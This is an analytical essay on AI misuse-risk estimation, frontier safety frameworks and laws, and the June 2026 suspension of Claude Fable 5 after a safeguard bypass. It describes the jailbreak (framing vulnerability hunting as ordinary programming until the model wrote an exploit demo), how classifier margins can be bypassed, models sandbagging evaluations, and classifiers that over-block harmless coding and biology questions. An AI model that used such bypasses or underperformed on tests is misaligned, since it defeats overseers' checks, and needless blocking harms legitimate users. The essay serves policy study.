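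If a developer has observed no misuse attempts in three years, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one attempt a year, but the developer has no reason to expect that many. It can reasonably argue for a lower estimate by citing how few people have both the motive and the skill for mass murder, but it should present this as a judgement about how the past applies to a new technology.

### When the analysis itself is wrong

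A calculated probability is correct only if the calculation behind it is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, 2010) explains why this matters most for very small probabilities, such as the chance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. If experts calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, the chance that they have made a mistake is far higher than one in a billion, and the true risk could be much larger than they calculated.

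The full probability therefore has two parts:

probability of harm = (chance that the analysis is sound × its result) + (chance that it is flawed × probability of harm in that case)

In the invented case, three days without a safeguard added a 7.8 in a million chance of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe during the outage if it is. The 99% chance that the analysis is sound contributes about 7.7 in a million (99% of 7.8), and the 1% chance that it is flawed contributes 100 in a million. The total is about 108 in a million, about 14 times the original figure.

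A 1% risk over three days is pessimistic. If 2% of attempts succeeded, it would require an attempt every six days. But the analysis might also have underestimated how much the model helps. If half of all attempts succeeded, two or three a year would be enough. The table gives the total for other assumptions, in chances per million:

| Chance that the analysis is flawed | 1% risk if flawed | 0.1% risk if flawed | 0.01% risk if flawed |
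|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,007 | 107 | 17 |
| 1% | 108 | 18 | 8.7 |
| 0.1% | 18 | 8.8 | 7.9 |

The possibility of error adds little to the total in the bottom right of the table, because the risk would be small even if the analysis were flawed. In the top left, it accounts for almost the whole total. If the developer found evidence that attempts were ten times rarer, its own estimate would fall from 7.8 to 0.78 in a million, but the total would still be about 101 in a million, given a 1% chance of a flaw and a 1% risk if there is one. If an independent review instead cut the chance of a flaw to 0.1%, the total would fall to 18 in a million.

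Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model built from it and in the calculation. Experts make such errors even when the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute very little. The misprinted equation in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues is a harmless example, because the code they outline for their jailbreak simulation doesn't use it. But a developer that copied the equation into its own software would get meaningless results.

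If tests miss some of what an AI model can do, perhaps because the model deliberately performs badly, every risk estimate that uses those tests will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other uncertainty in their calculations if they included it.

The argument's weak point is that nobody can calculate the chance of an unknown mistake, so the 1% figures are guesses too. They can help show how much confidence a claim requires, but they can't make a doubtful estimate reliable. If a flawed analysis could be hiding a 1% risk, the developer would have to be about 99.9% sure of its analysis before the risk from a possible error fell below the risk it had estimated.

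### Whether a rough estimate is better than none

Estimating how likely misuse is remains useful despite these problems, because a developer that leaves a classifier off over a weekend has already acted on some belief about the chance of an attack. If it keeps that belief vague, nobody can tell whether the belief is reasonable. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but they consider an uncertain model generally more helpful than none.

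Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Murray and colleagues observe that a prediction of "significantly" more harm is hard to disprove. If analysts predict a tenfold increase in cybercrime losses and the yearly figures stay flat, they know they need to revise something. Nobody can check an estimate of mass-casualty attacks this way, but numbers would still help two experts who disagree about the total find out whether they differ on the number of attackers, the attackers' persistence or the model's abilities.

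A figure such as 7.8 in a million can be mistaken for a measurement. A developer can guard against this by working out how wrong its estimate would have to be to change the decision. Suppose it has set a limit of 1 in 100,000 for a single outage. If there is one attempt every 20 years, a three-day outage meets the limit, but it would not if attempts were 28% more frequent. Nobody can estimate the rate of such attempts that precisely, so the calculation can't justify the outage.

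If the developer estimates one attempt every 2,000 years, the true rate could be 128 times higher before the outage exceeded the limit. Human and simulated experts' estimates for ransomware differed by more than a factor of ten, even though there are thousands of real cases, so a margin of ten would be too small for biological attacks. A margin of 128 is more reassuring, provided that the developer has counted the extra attempts that news of the outage might attract.

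## What AI frameworks and laws require

A developer can judge whether its estimate of misuse risk is low enough only if someone has set a limit. In US nuclear power, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets that limit. Developers of the most capable AI models largely write their own safety rules, and the new laws mainly require them to publish and follow those rules.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the model abilities that the company considers most dangerous, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the safeguards a model with those abilities needs. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties. When publishing the latter, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

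OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but Version 2 is still the latest published text. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that at the end of September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
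| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | Company policy |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Company policy written to meet legal duties |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | 24 February 2026 | Company policy |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | September 2025 | Company policy |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, Safety and Security chapter | 10 July 2025 | Voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act |
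| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | State law |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | State law |

### How likelihood enters the decision

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI evaluates "the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur", taking its safeguards into account. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm. OpenAI can release such a model only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

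In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means, but the framework gives no number. In the invented case, a bypassed classifier leads to 10,000 deaths once every 2,000 years on average. Those deaths are clearly severe harm, but the framework offers no way to decide whether once every 2,000 years is rare enough.

In a footnote to its framework, OpenAI accepts that new kinds of severe risk may need significant safeguards even if the harm has never happened, so the absence of past harm isn't enough to justify a degraded safeguard. OpenAI also says the danger of a High-capability biology model is an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks. It therefore can't consistently assume that attacks will stay as rare as they were before such models existed.

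The Frontier Governance Framework bases the acceptance of remaining risk on "the scale and probability of harm", with safety margins. As an example of caution, OpenAI mentions treating a model as dangerous when it can't rule out that the model has reached a capability threshold. It did this with its Astra model in August 2026, as *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains. This example concerns doubt about what a model can do, and OpenAI gives no similar example for doubt about how many people will attack.

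Companies that sign the EU Code must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, though they may do so in words instead of numbers. They set their own acceptance criteria, usually as tiers of model capability, and add a safety margin, which must allow for the possibility that someone circumvents or deactivates the safeguards. A signatory therefore has to consider a degraded safeguard before release, but it decides how large the margin should be.

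California's SB 53 covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A developer could argue that a very unlikely attack is not a material risk, and the law sets no probability threshold for deciding this. New York's RAISE Act might have been stricter, because the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final law dropped the ban and mostly follows California's approach.

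### Whether the standard assumes an attack

The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI defend a release with three kinds of claim about malicious users:

| Claim | What OpenAI would have to show |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Malicious users can't get the dangerous help out of the model |
| Usage monitoring | Monitors stop malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm |
| Trust-based access | The people who get access won't use the model to cause severe harm |

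OpenAI can test the claims about robustness and monitoring by attacking its own system. For example, it can measure how often expert attackers succeed with given resources, a rate that doesn't depend on how many real attackers there are. The claim about trust-based access, however, is an argument that misuse is unlikely. It is easier to defend than a claim about the general public because OpenAI can check who its approved users are and withdraw their access. OpenAI can't make this claim when a classifier fails on a model that is open to everyone.

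The framework calls for "one or more" of these claims for each "plausible known" route to severe harm. OpenAI could therefore rely on robustness alone, which the single-failure rule for airliners wouldn't allow.

Anthropic used to have a standard close to the NRC's operability test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, revised in 2026) quotes it from version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The standard required that attackers with realistic access and resources be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. Whether a safeguard met this standard did not depend on whether anyone attacked it that year.

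Anthropic has since replaced that version with Version 3, which centres on regular public reports about the overall risk from its models, along with a roadmap of safety goals. Stelling and colleagues note that it also removed Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally. A judgement about overall risk can consider how rarely people attack, so Version 3 leaves more room for the low-likelihood argument than the old wording did.

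The EU Code requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaking as an example. This standard also assumes that somebody is trying to get past the safeguards. SB 53 has no such standard. It requires a large developer to describe how it applies safeguards and how it reviews their adequacy before deploying a model, but it doesn't define "adequate".

### When a safeguard fails after release

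OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has one sentence on safeguards that stop working. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are "not working as expected", it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. The framework sets no deadline for the review and doesn't commit OpenAI to restricting the model in the meantime.

The review goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee appointed by OpenAI's leadership, and the company can ask for a faster review if a severe risk develops quickly. The group's recommendation isn't binding. The leadership makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk, though OpenAI's board can reverse that decision. This process establishes who decides, but it doesn't set required actions and deadlines like those a reactor operator must follow when a pump is inoperable.

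The framework mentions "time to patching a new known jailbreak" only as an example of how OpenAI might measure its monitoring. A significant change in how OpenAI offers a model can also trigger a new assessment. For example, OpenAI would have to reassess a model after adding a major feature that made the old safeguards report out of date. A newly discovered jailbreak can make the report just as out of date, but it doesn't change how OpenAI offers the model, so only the sentence about failing safeguards clearly applies.

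Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI records its reasons for accepting a risk, along with foreseeable conditions under which those reasons "may no longer hold". One such condition could be that somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on most of a fixed set of dangerous questions. If OpenAI had listed that condition in advance, it would find it hard to argue later that such a jailbreak didn't matter. The passage doesn't set a deadline for acting once a condition is met.

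This follows the EU Code, under which companies include these conditions in a report to the European Commission's AI Office. They must update the report when they have reason to believe something has seriously undermined their justification. If the risk is no longer acceptable, they have to make it acceptable again before they proceed, if necessary by restricting or withdrawing the model. So a signatory can't simply leave a serious weakness in place, although it judges for itself whether the risk has become unacceptable.

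Google DeepMind has given itself more discretion over updating its safety cases. Under version 2.0 of its framework, it "will" update its safety case after further tests and changes in its understanding of the threat. Stelling and colleagues compared this with version 3.0 and found that safety cases now "may be updated if deemed necessary".

The laws are more precise about reporting harm than about repairing safeguards:

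| Text | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
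| SB 53 | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours |

Under California's SB 53, a critical safety incident usually involves death, injury, or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A jailbreak that anyone could copy but nobody has yet used for harm doesn't fit the definition. The New York bill of June 2025 would have gone further by covering the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" if there was evidence that the failure increased the risk of critical harm. The definition in New York's final law is closer to California's.

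If a developer has to report only after someone is hurt, it can leave a rarely tested safeguard broken for years without any regulator knowing. Nuclear inspectors, by comparison, review operability decisions every year, even at a plant that has never had an accident.

### Responses to events nobody foresaw

The Preparedness Framework covers "plausible known" routes to harm, so it leaves out kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet. According to Stelling and colleagues, an earlier draft included a "dedicated workstream" for finding new kinds of risk. Nine of the twelve companies they assessed scored 0% on looking for unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%.

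OpenAI also "deprioritized" safety drills in version 2, preferring to test its safeguards by continuously attacking them. Such testing is better than drills at finding weaknesses, but it doesn't give staff practice in responding after a safeguard has failed. The NRC also dropped mandatory drills from its rule on severe events, but it kept the requirement to have a working response. NVIDIA's framework still commits the company to regular drills.

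OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework partly fills the gap. OpenAI has a broad incident response plan and teams that contain incidents and look for their causes. It may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user or the press. Such a plan can help with an event nobody predicted, as long as the teams have a way to limit the harm. The public document doesn't specify how quickly they must be able to cut off a model.

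SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to follow those descriptions. The EU Code adds open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Neither requires a developer to have a tested way of shutting a model down. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully and promptly, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

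### Low likelihood and marginal risk

A developer can also defend a weak safeguard by arguing that attackers could get the same help from another company's model. This is an argument about marginal risk, and it could hold even if there were a thousand attempts a year. The Preparedness Framework has a clause for it. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

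- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause doesn't refer to how often people attempt misuse. OpenAI couldn't invoke it on the grounds that attacks are rare or that it had found a jailbreak in its own model. It also couldn't use the clause to leave a weakness open in secret.

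The clause works well while the rival's model stays available. Suppose attempts succeed 2% of the time with the rival's unprotected model, and OpenAI lets the success rate on an equally capable model rise from 0.1% to 1%. Attackers who know this have no reason to switch, so the change adds little harm. If the rival then tightens its safeguards, the third condition would require OpenAI to tighten its own. But if the rival withdraws its model, the clause doesn't explicitly require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards. If attackers then made one attempt every 20 years using OpenAI's model, and each success killed 10,000 people, the expected toll would be 5 deaths a year instead of 0.5.

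OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't attach the three conditions to this comparison, so a rival's weak safeguards could count in favour of a release without OpenAI having to say so publicly.

OpenAI's framework sets its biological threshold by how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, before today's chatbots existed. A model therefore doesn't fall below the threshold because a competitor has released something equally dangerous. SB 53 has a similar limit. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form in a source such as a textbook, but the source can't be another AI model of the same general kind, which rules out a competitor's chatbot.

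Other companies' clauses offer less protection. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows comparisons with competitors to justify releasing a model, and Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure themselves against each other, one company's lower standards can lower everyone's. The Frontier Model Forum replies that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI's third condition partly addresses the warning about lower standards because it requires the company to remain more careful than the least careful developer.

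### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, who worked with the non-profit SaferAI, compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company's decisions. Scores for each criterion range from 0%, if the framework doesn't address it, to 100%, if the framework meets the highest possible standard. Saying that the company "will" do something scores higher than saying that it "may consider" doing it.

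| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% |
| A framework with the best-scoring practice on every criterion | 54% |

No company defined the most risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. Meta, OpenAI and the coding company Magic each got 10% on this criterion for taking a small step towards doing so. OpenAI, for example, put numbers on severe harm but didn't say how probable such harm could be before the risk became unacceptable. The NRC's limits on added risk specify both a type of accident and a probability.

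The companies did no better at setting numerical requirements for safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts may succeed. None scored above 10% on this measure. This gap is harder to excuse than the missing risk limit, because a company can measure how often its own testers get past a classifier. Without such a requirement, it can't say when a degraded safeguard is no longer good enough.

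The scores measure only what a company has promised in one type of document, so they don't reflect good practices it hasn't published or promises it has broken. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from an earlier proposal by SaferAI, which helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%, write its framework. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score so others can check them.

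### Developers' judgement or fixed rules

Developers have good reasons for wanting discretion. They know their models better than any regulator, and those models change within months. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" but finds it hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. A fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe could also do harm if companies met it by choosing convenient estimates. Requiring developers to take a model offline for every jailbreak would hurt many honest users over minor weaknesses.

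The case for fixed rules is that the executives who decide whether a weakness is tolerable also lose revenue if they withdraw the model. They can also change the standard. Stelling and colleagues record that between February and August 2025, xAI weakened its promise to have outside testers check its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it explained why at length, which makes the change easier to judge.

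Vague wording in a framework can cause disputes about which safeguards it requires. Fortune (2026) describes one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High-risk in cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had left out safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required against a model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods. The framework partly supports both readings, because this condition appears in its description of the risk but not in the list of required safeguards beside it.

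Even the framework's strictest rule leaves much to OpenAI's discretion. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which it writes itself. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not yet done so when it concluded in August 2026 that Astra might have reached it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused, while others continued under its strictest security controls. The company acted cautiously, but outsiders had no published standard to check its decision against.

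*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, describes version 2 of the framework as clearly better than the previous version but not much of a commitment, because it generally doesn't state how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

SB 53 legally requires a company to follow its own framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This strengthens the company's commitments but also gives it a reason to make fewer of them. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the law. Breaking the Preparedness Framework's rule about halting development might therefore not violate the duty to follow the designated framework, although the law separately forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic also published a separate compliance document in December 2025.

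Regulators could write rules that don't depend on estimates nobody can make well. For example, they could hold each developer to a specification written before release, and set deadlines for testing reported jailbreaks against it and for making repairs. The developer would still need judgement to write the specification and choose the repair, but it couldn't cite the rarity of attacks to justify delaying indefinitely. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing its most serious internal alerts suggests that such deadlines are possible in AI. A deadline for jailbreaks could be longer, since staff need time to reproduce one and measure how much it weakens the safeguard.

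## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed publicly over whether Claude Fable 5 could stay in use after one of its safeguards was bypassed. The government wanted the model fixed or withdrawn, while Anthropic wanted to keep it online. Anthropic argued mainly that the marginal risk was low because the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from weaker models. It did not base its case on attackers being rare.

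### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public at the same time as it released Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep everyone else from using those abilities.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review their paper, describes the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it revealed the vulnerabilities when the researchers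 presented the work as ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
| 11–12 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to senior US officials |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users |
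| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff met government specialists in Washington |
| 26 June | The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned with a new classifier |

Accounts of Jassy's role differ. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites several reports that Jassy raised concerns about the model after his researchers tested it. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, cites a Financial Times report that Jassy discussed only broader worries about advanced models. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the vulnerabilities. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), the agency replied that Fable 5's safeguards could be stripped away. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan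 that the company then had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

The order came in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic would need a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

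### The government's reasons

According to NewsTimes, Lutnick's letter cited laws on exporting civilian technology with intelligence uses but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* describes the same concern.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave a fuller account on social media the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks doubted that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could be minor.

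In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that other departments did not review the decision, and that Kessler said the rules didn't require them to. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers there tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The NSA could still be right, since even the strongest safeguard on the market can have a way round it.

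None of these officials relied on an estimate of how often people would attack. The nearest thing to evidence of real misuse was a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the bypass. Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and thezvi cites a later report that the suspicion came from confusion with an earlier incident.

The government's approach was close to the NRC's operability test, because the government assumed somebody would use the bypass and considered what could follow. The export attorney Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the legal case for this approach. Export controls have long covered software and other intangible technology, and they are meant for technology like an advanced AI model with both civilian and military uses.

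There was also a practical case for acting first, because officials had little time to judge the report and a suspension, unlike a successful cyberattack, could be reversed. Even thezvi, who considered the government's technical claims nonsense, thought Anthropic should have taken the model down while it argued. He wanted to establish that developers comply with such requests, because a later one might be better founded.

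### Anthropic's case for staying online

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the suspension, described the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor. Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

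Anthropic also relied on other layers of protection, such as monitoring, for which it keeps customers' data for 30 days. It warned that if the government withdrew models over narrow jailbreaks, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones. That is a good objection to permanently withdrawing a model over any weakness at all. It is a weaker objection to a pause of a day or two while both sides run tests, although this pause lasted almost three weeks.

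The company came closest to arguing that misuse was unlikely when it said it had received no reports of a concerning jailbreak leading to a harmful result. Fable 5 had been public for three days. By the statistical rule of three, that period without an incident rules out only rates above about one incident a day.

Many independent experts sided with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 125 cybersecurity leaders, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the NSA, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to SC Media, the signatories called Mythos-class models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which conflicts with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's paper. The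 letter is therefore better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of what the bypass could do.

### What the comparison with weaker models leaves open

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 on vulnerabilities that were already public or that they had planted themselves. Weaker models could find those too, so the test didn't require Fable 5's special abilities. Someone who used the same technique on harder code might have got more useful results.

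The best reply to Anthropic is that a safeguard's failure matters even when the result is harmless. thezvi illustrates this with a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, where the open cage matters more than the meal. He doesn't think the argument applies here, but he proposes an experiment that could prove him wrong. Testers would take real, unrepaired code in which Mythos had found and exploited a vulnerability that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Some would attack it with Fable 5 and the bypass, and others with the two weaker models, and none would know in advance where to look. If the Fable 5 group did better, that would show that the bypass adds capability.

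Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. A result from thezvi's experiment would be stronger evidence because the experiment could detect a difference if there were one.

Other testers had already found weaknesses. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recounts that Britain's AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and extended the method to long agent tasks within days. Anthropic reported this in the document that describes the model, adding that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic had therefore released the model knowing that skilled people could get past some of its safeguards, and it defended the release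 on the grounds that they gained little and had to work hard to do it.

### Bypasses that reach only the safety margin

As a safety margin, Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, and this margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A margin helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and the requests that would help an attacker score above 70. The developer could block everything above 70, or add a margin and block everything above 40. Then someone finds a wording that lowers any request's score by 20 points. A dangerous request that used to score 75 now scores 55, which gets it past the threshold of 70 but not the threshold of 40. With the margin, the new wording lets through only requests that used to score between 40 and 60, which are probably harmless. A wording that lowered scores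 by 40 points would get the same dangerous request past both thresholds.

A bypass that reaches only the margin removes some protection but releases nothing dangerous. In the NRC's terms, the classifier would be degraded but operable, as long as its specification covers only the dangerous requests. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June into this minor category. The developer still has to find out how much of the margin is left, because the first person to report a bypass may not have found everything it can unlock.

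Amazon's bypass doesn't fit the category perfectly. After the model's return, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers should block. Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find counts as low-risk, and the classifiers are meant to block only part of it. But developing exploits is listed as a high-risk activity that Fable 5 should refuse, and Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating one. Attackers gained little because other models can write the same code, but that doesn't show that the classifier worked.

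Moussouris argues that there was no bypass. She says defenders need to repair code and then check that the repair works, and that the model was helping with this. This makes the specification harder to write, because a good test of a repair can look a lot like an attack. It would have helped if Anthropic and the government had agreed before the release whether such tests were allowed, but the detailed list came too late to settle anything in June.

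### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that the little that gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only this technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks others.

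Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. She was wrong about blocking the technique, if Anthropic's figure is right, but the model did get worse for defenders. Anthropic admits that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though its announcement doesn't say how many. *Redeploying Fable 5* promised to reduce these errors over time. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model also blocked basic biology questions after its return. Moussouris published a follow-up in July titled *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

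The rarity of attackers does affect how many honest requests are blocked for each attack. Suppose one coding request in 100,000 comes from an attacker using the technique, and the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 1% of honest requests. It would block about 1,000 honest requests for every attack. If Opus 4.8 could have helped the attacker just as much, those users get a weaker answer for almost no benefit. But if each attack could shut down a hospital, blocking those 1,000 requests would be well worth it.

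The suspension did much more harm while it lasted. It cut off a model that, by Anthropic's count, was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The Next Web's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5* (2026) reports that about 200 firms had been using Mythos for defensive work before the shutdown. The government's order also covered Mythos 5, even though the bypass concerned safeguards that kept the public from using abilities those firms were already allowed to use.

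The two sides ended the dispute without agreeing on how serious the bypass had been. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for current and future models and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

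### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published the severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to get the level.

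| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

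If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, it gets CJS-0 without further scoring. Assessors compare the jailbreak with the tools available when they score it, so the jailbreak that finds Log4Shell has dropped from serious to zero since 2021. OpenAI's biological threshold instead keeps its 2021 baseline.

A moving baseline suits the Fable 5 case fairly well. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 on Amazon's examples, is open-source, so attackers could keep using it even if its developer withdrew it, which they couldn't do with a hosted model.

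Likelihood affects the score through ease of weaponization and discoverability, which influence how many people could use a jailbreak but not how many want to. Because assessors add the scores, secrecy can lower a jailbreak's total but can't cancel its points for capability and breadth. Only a capability gain of zero can cancel those points. Assessors would also have to rescore a jailbreak when news of it spreads, since publicity can attract attackers as well as inform them.

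Assessors may raise the calculated level but may not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, if no repair is possible soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another known weakness. A developer that calculated CJS-3 could not reduce it to CJS-2 on the grounds that hardly anyone would attack.

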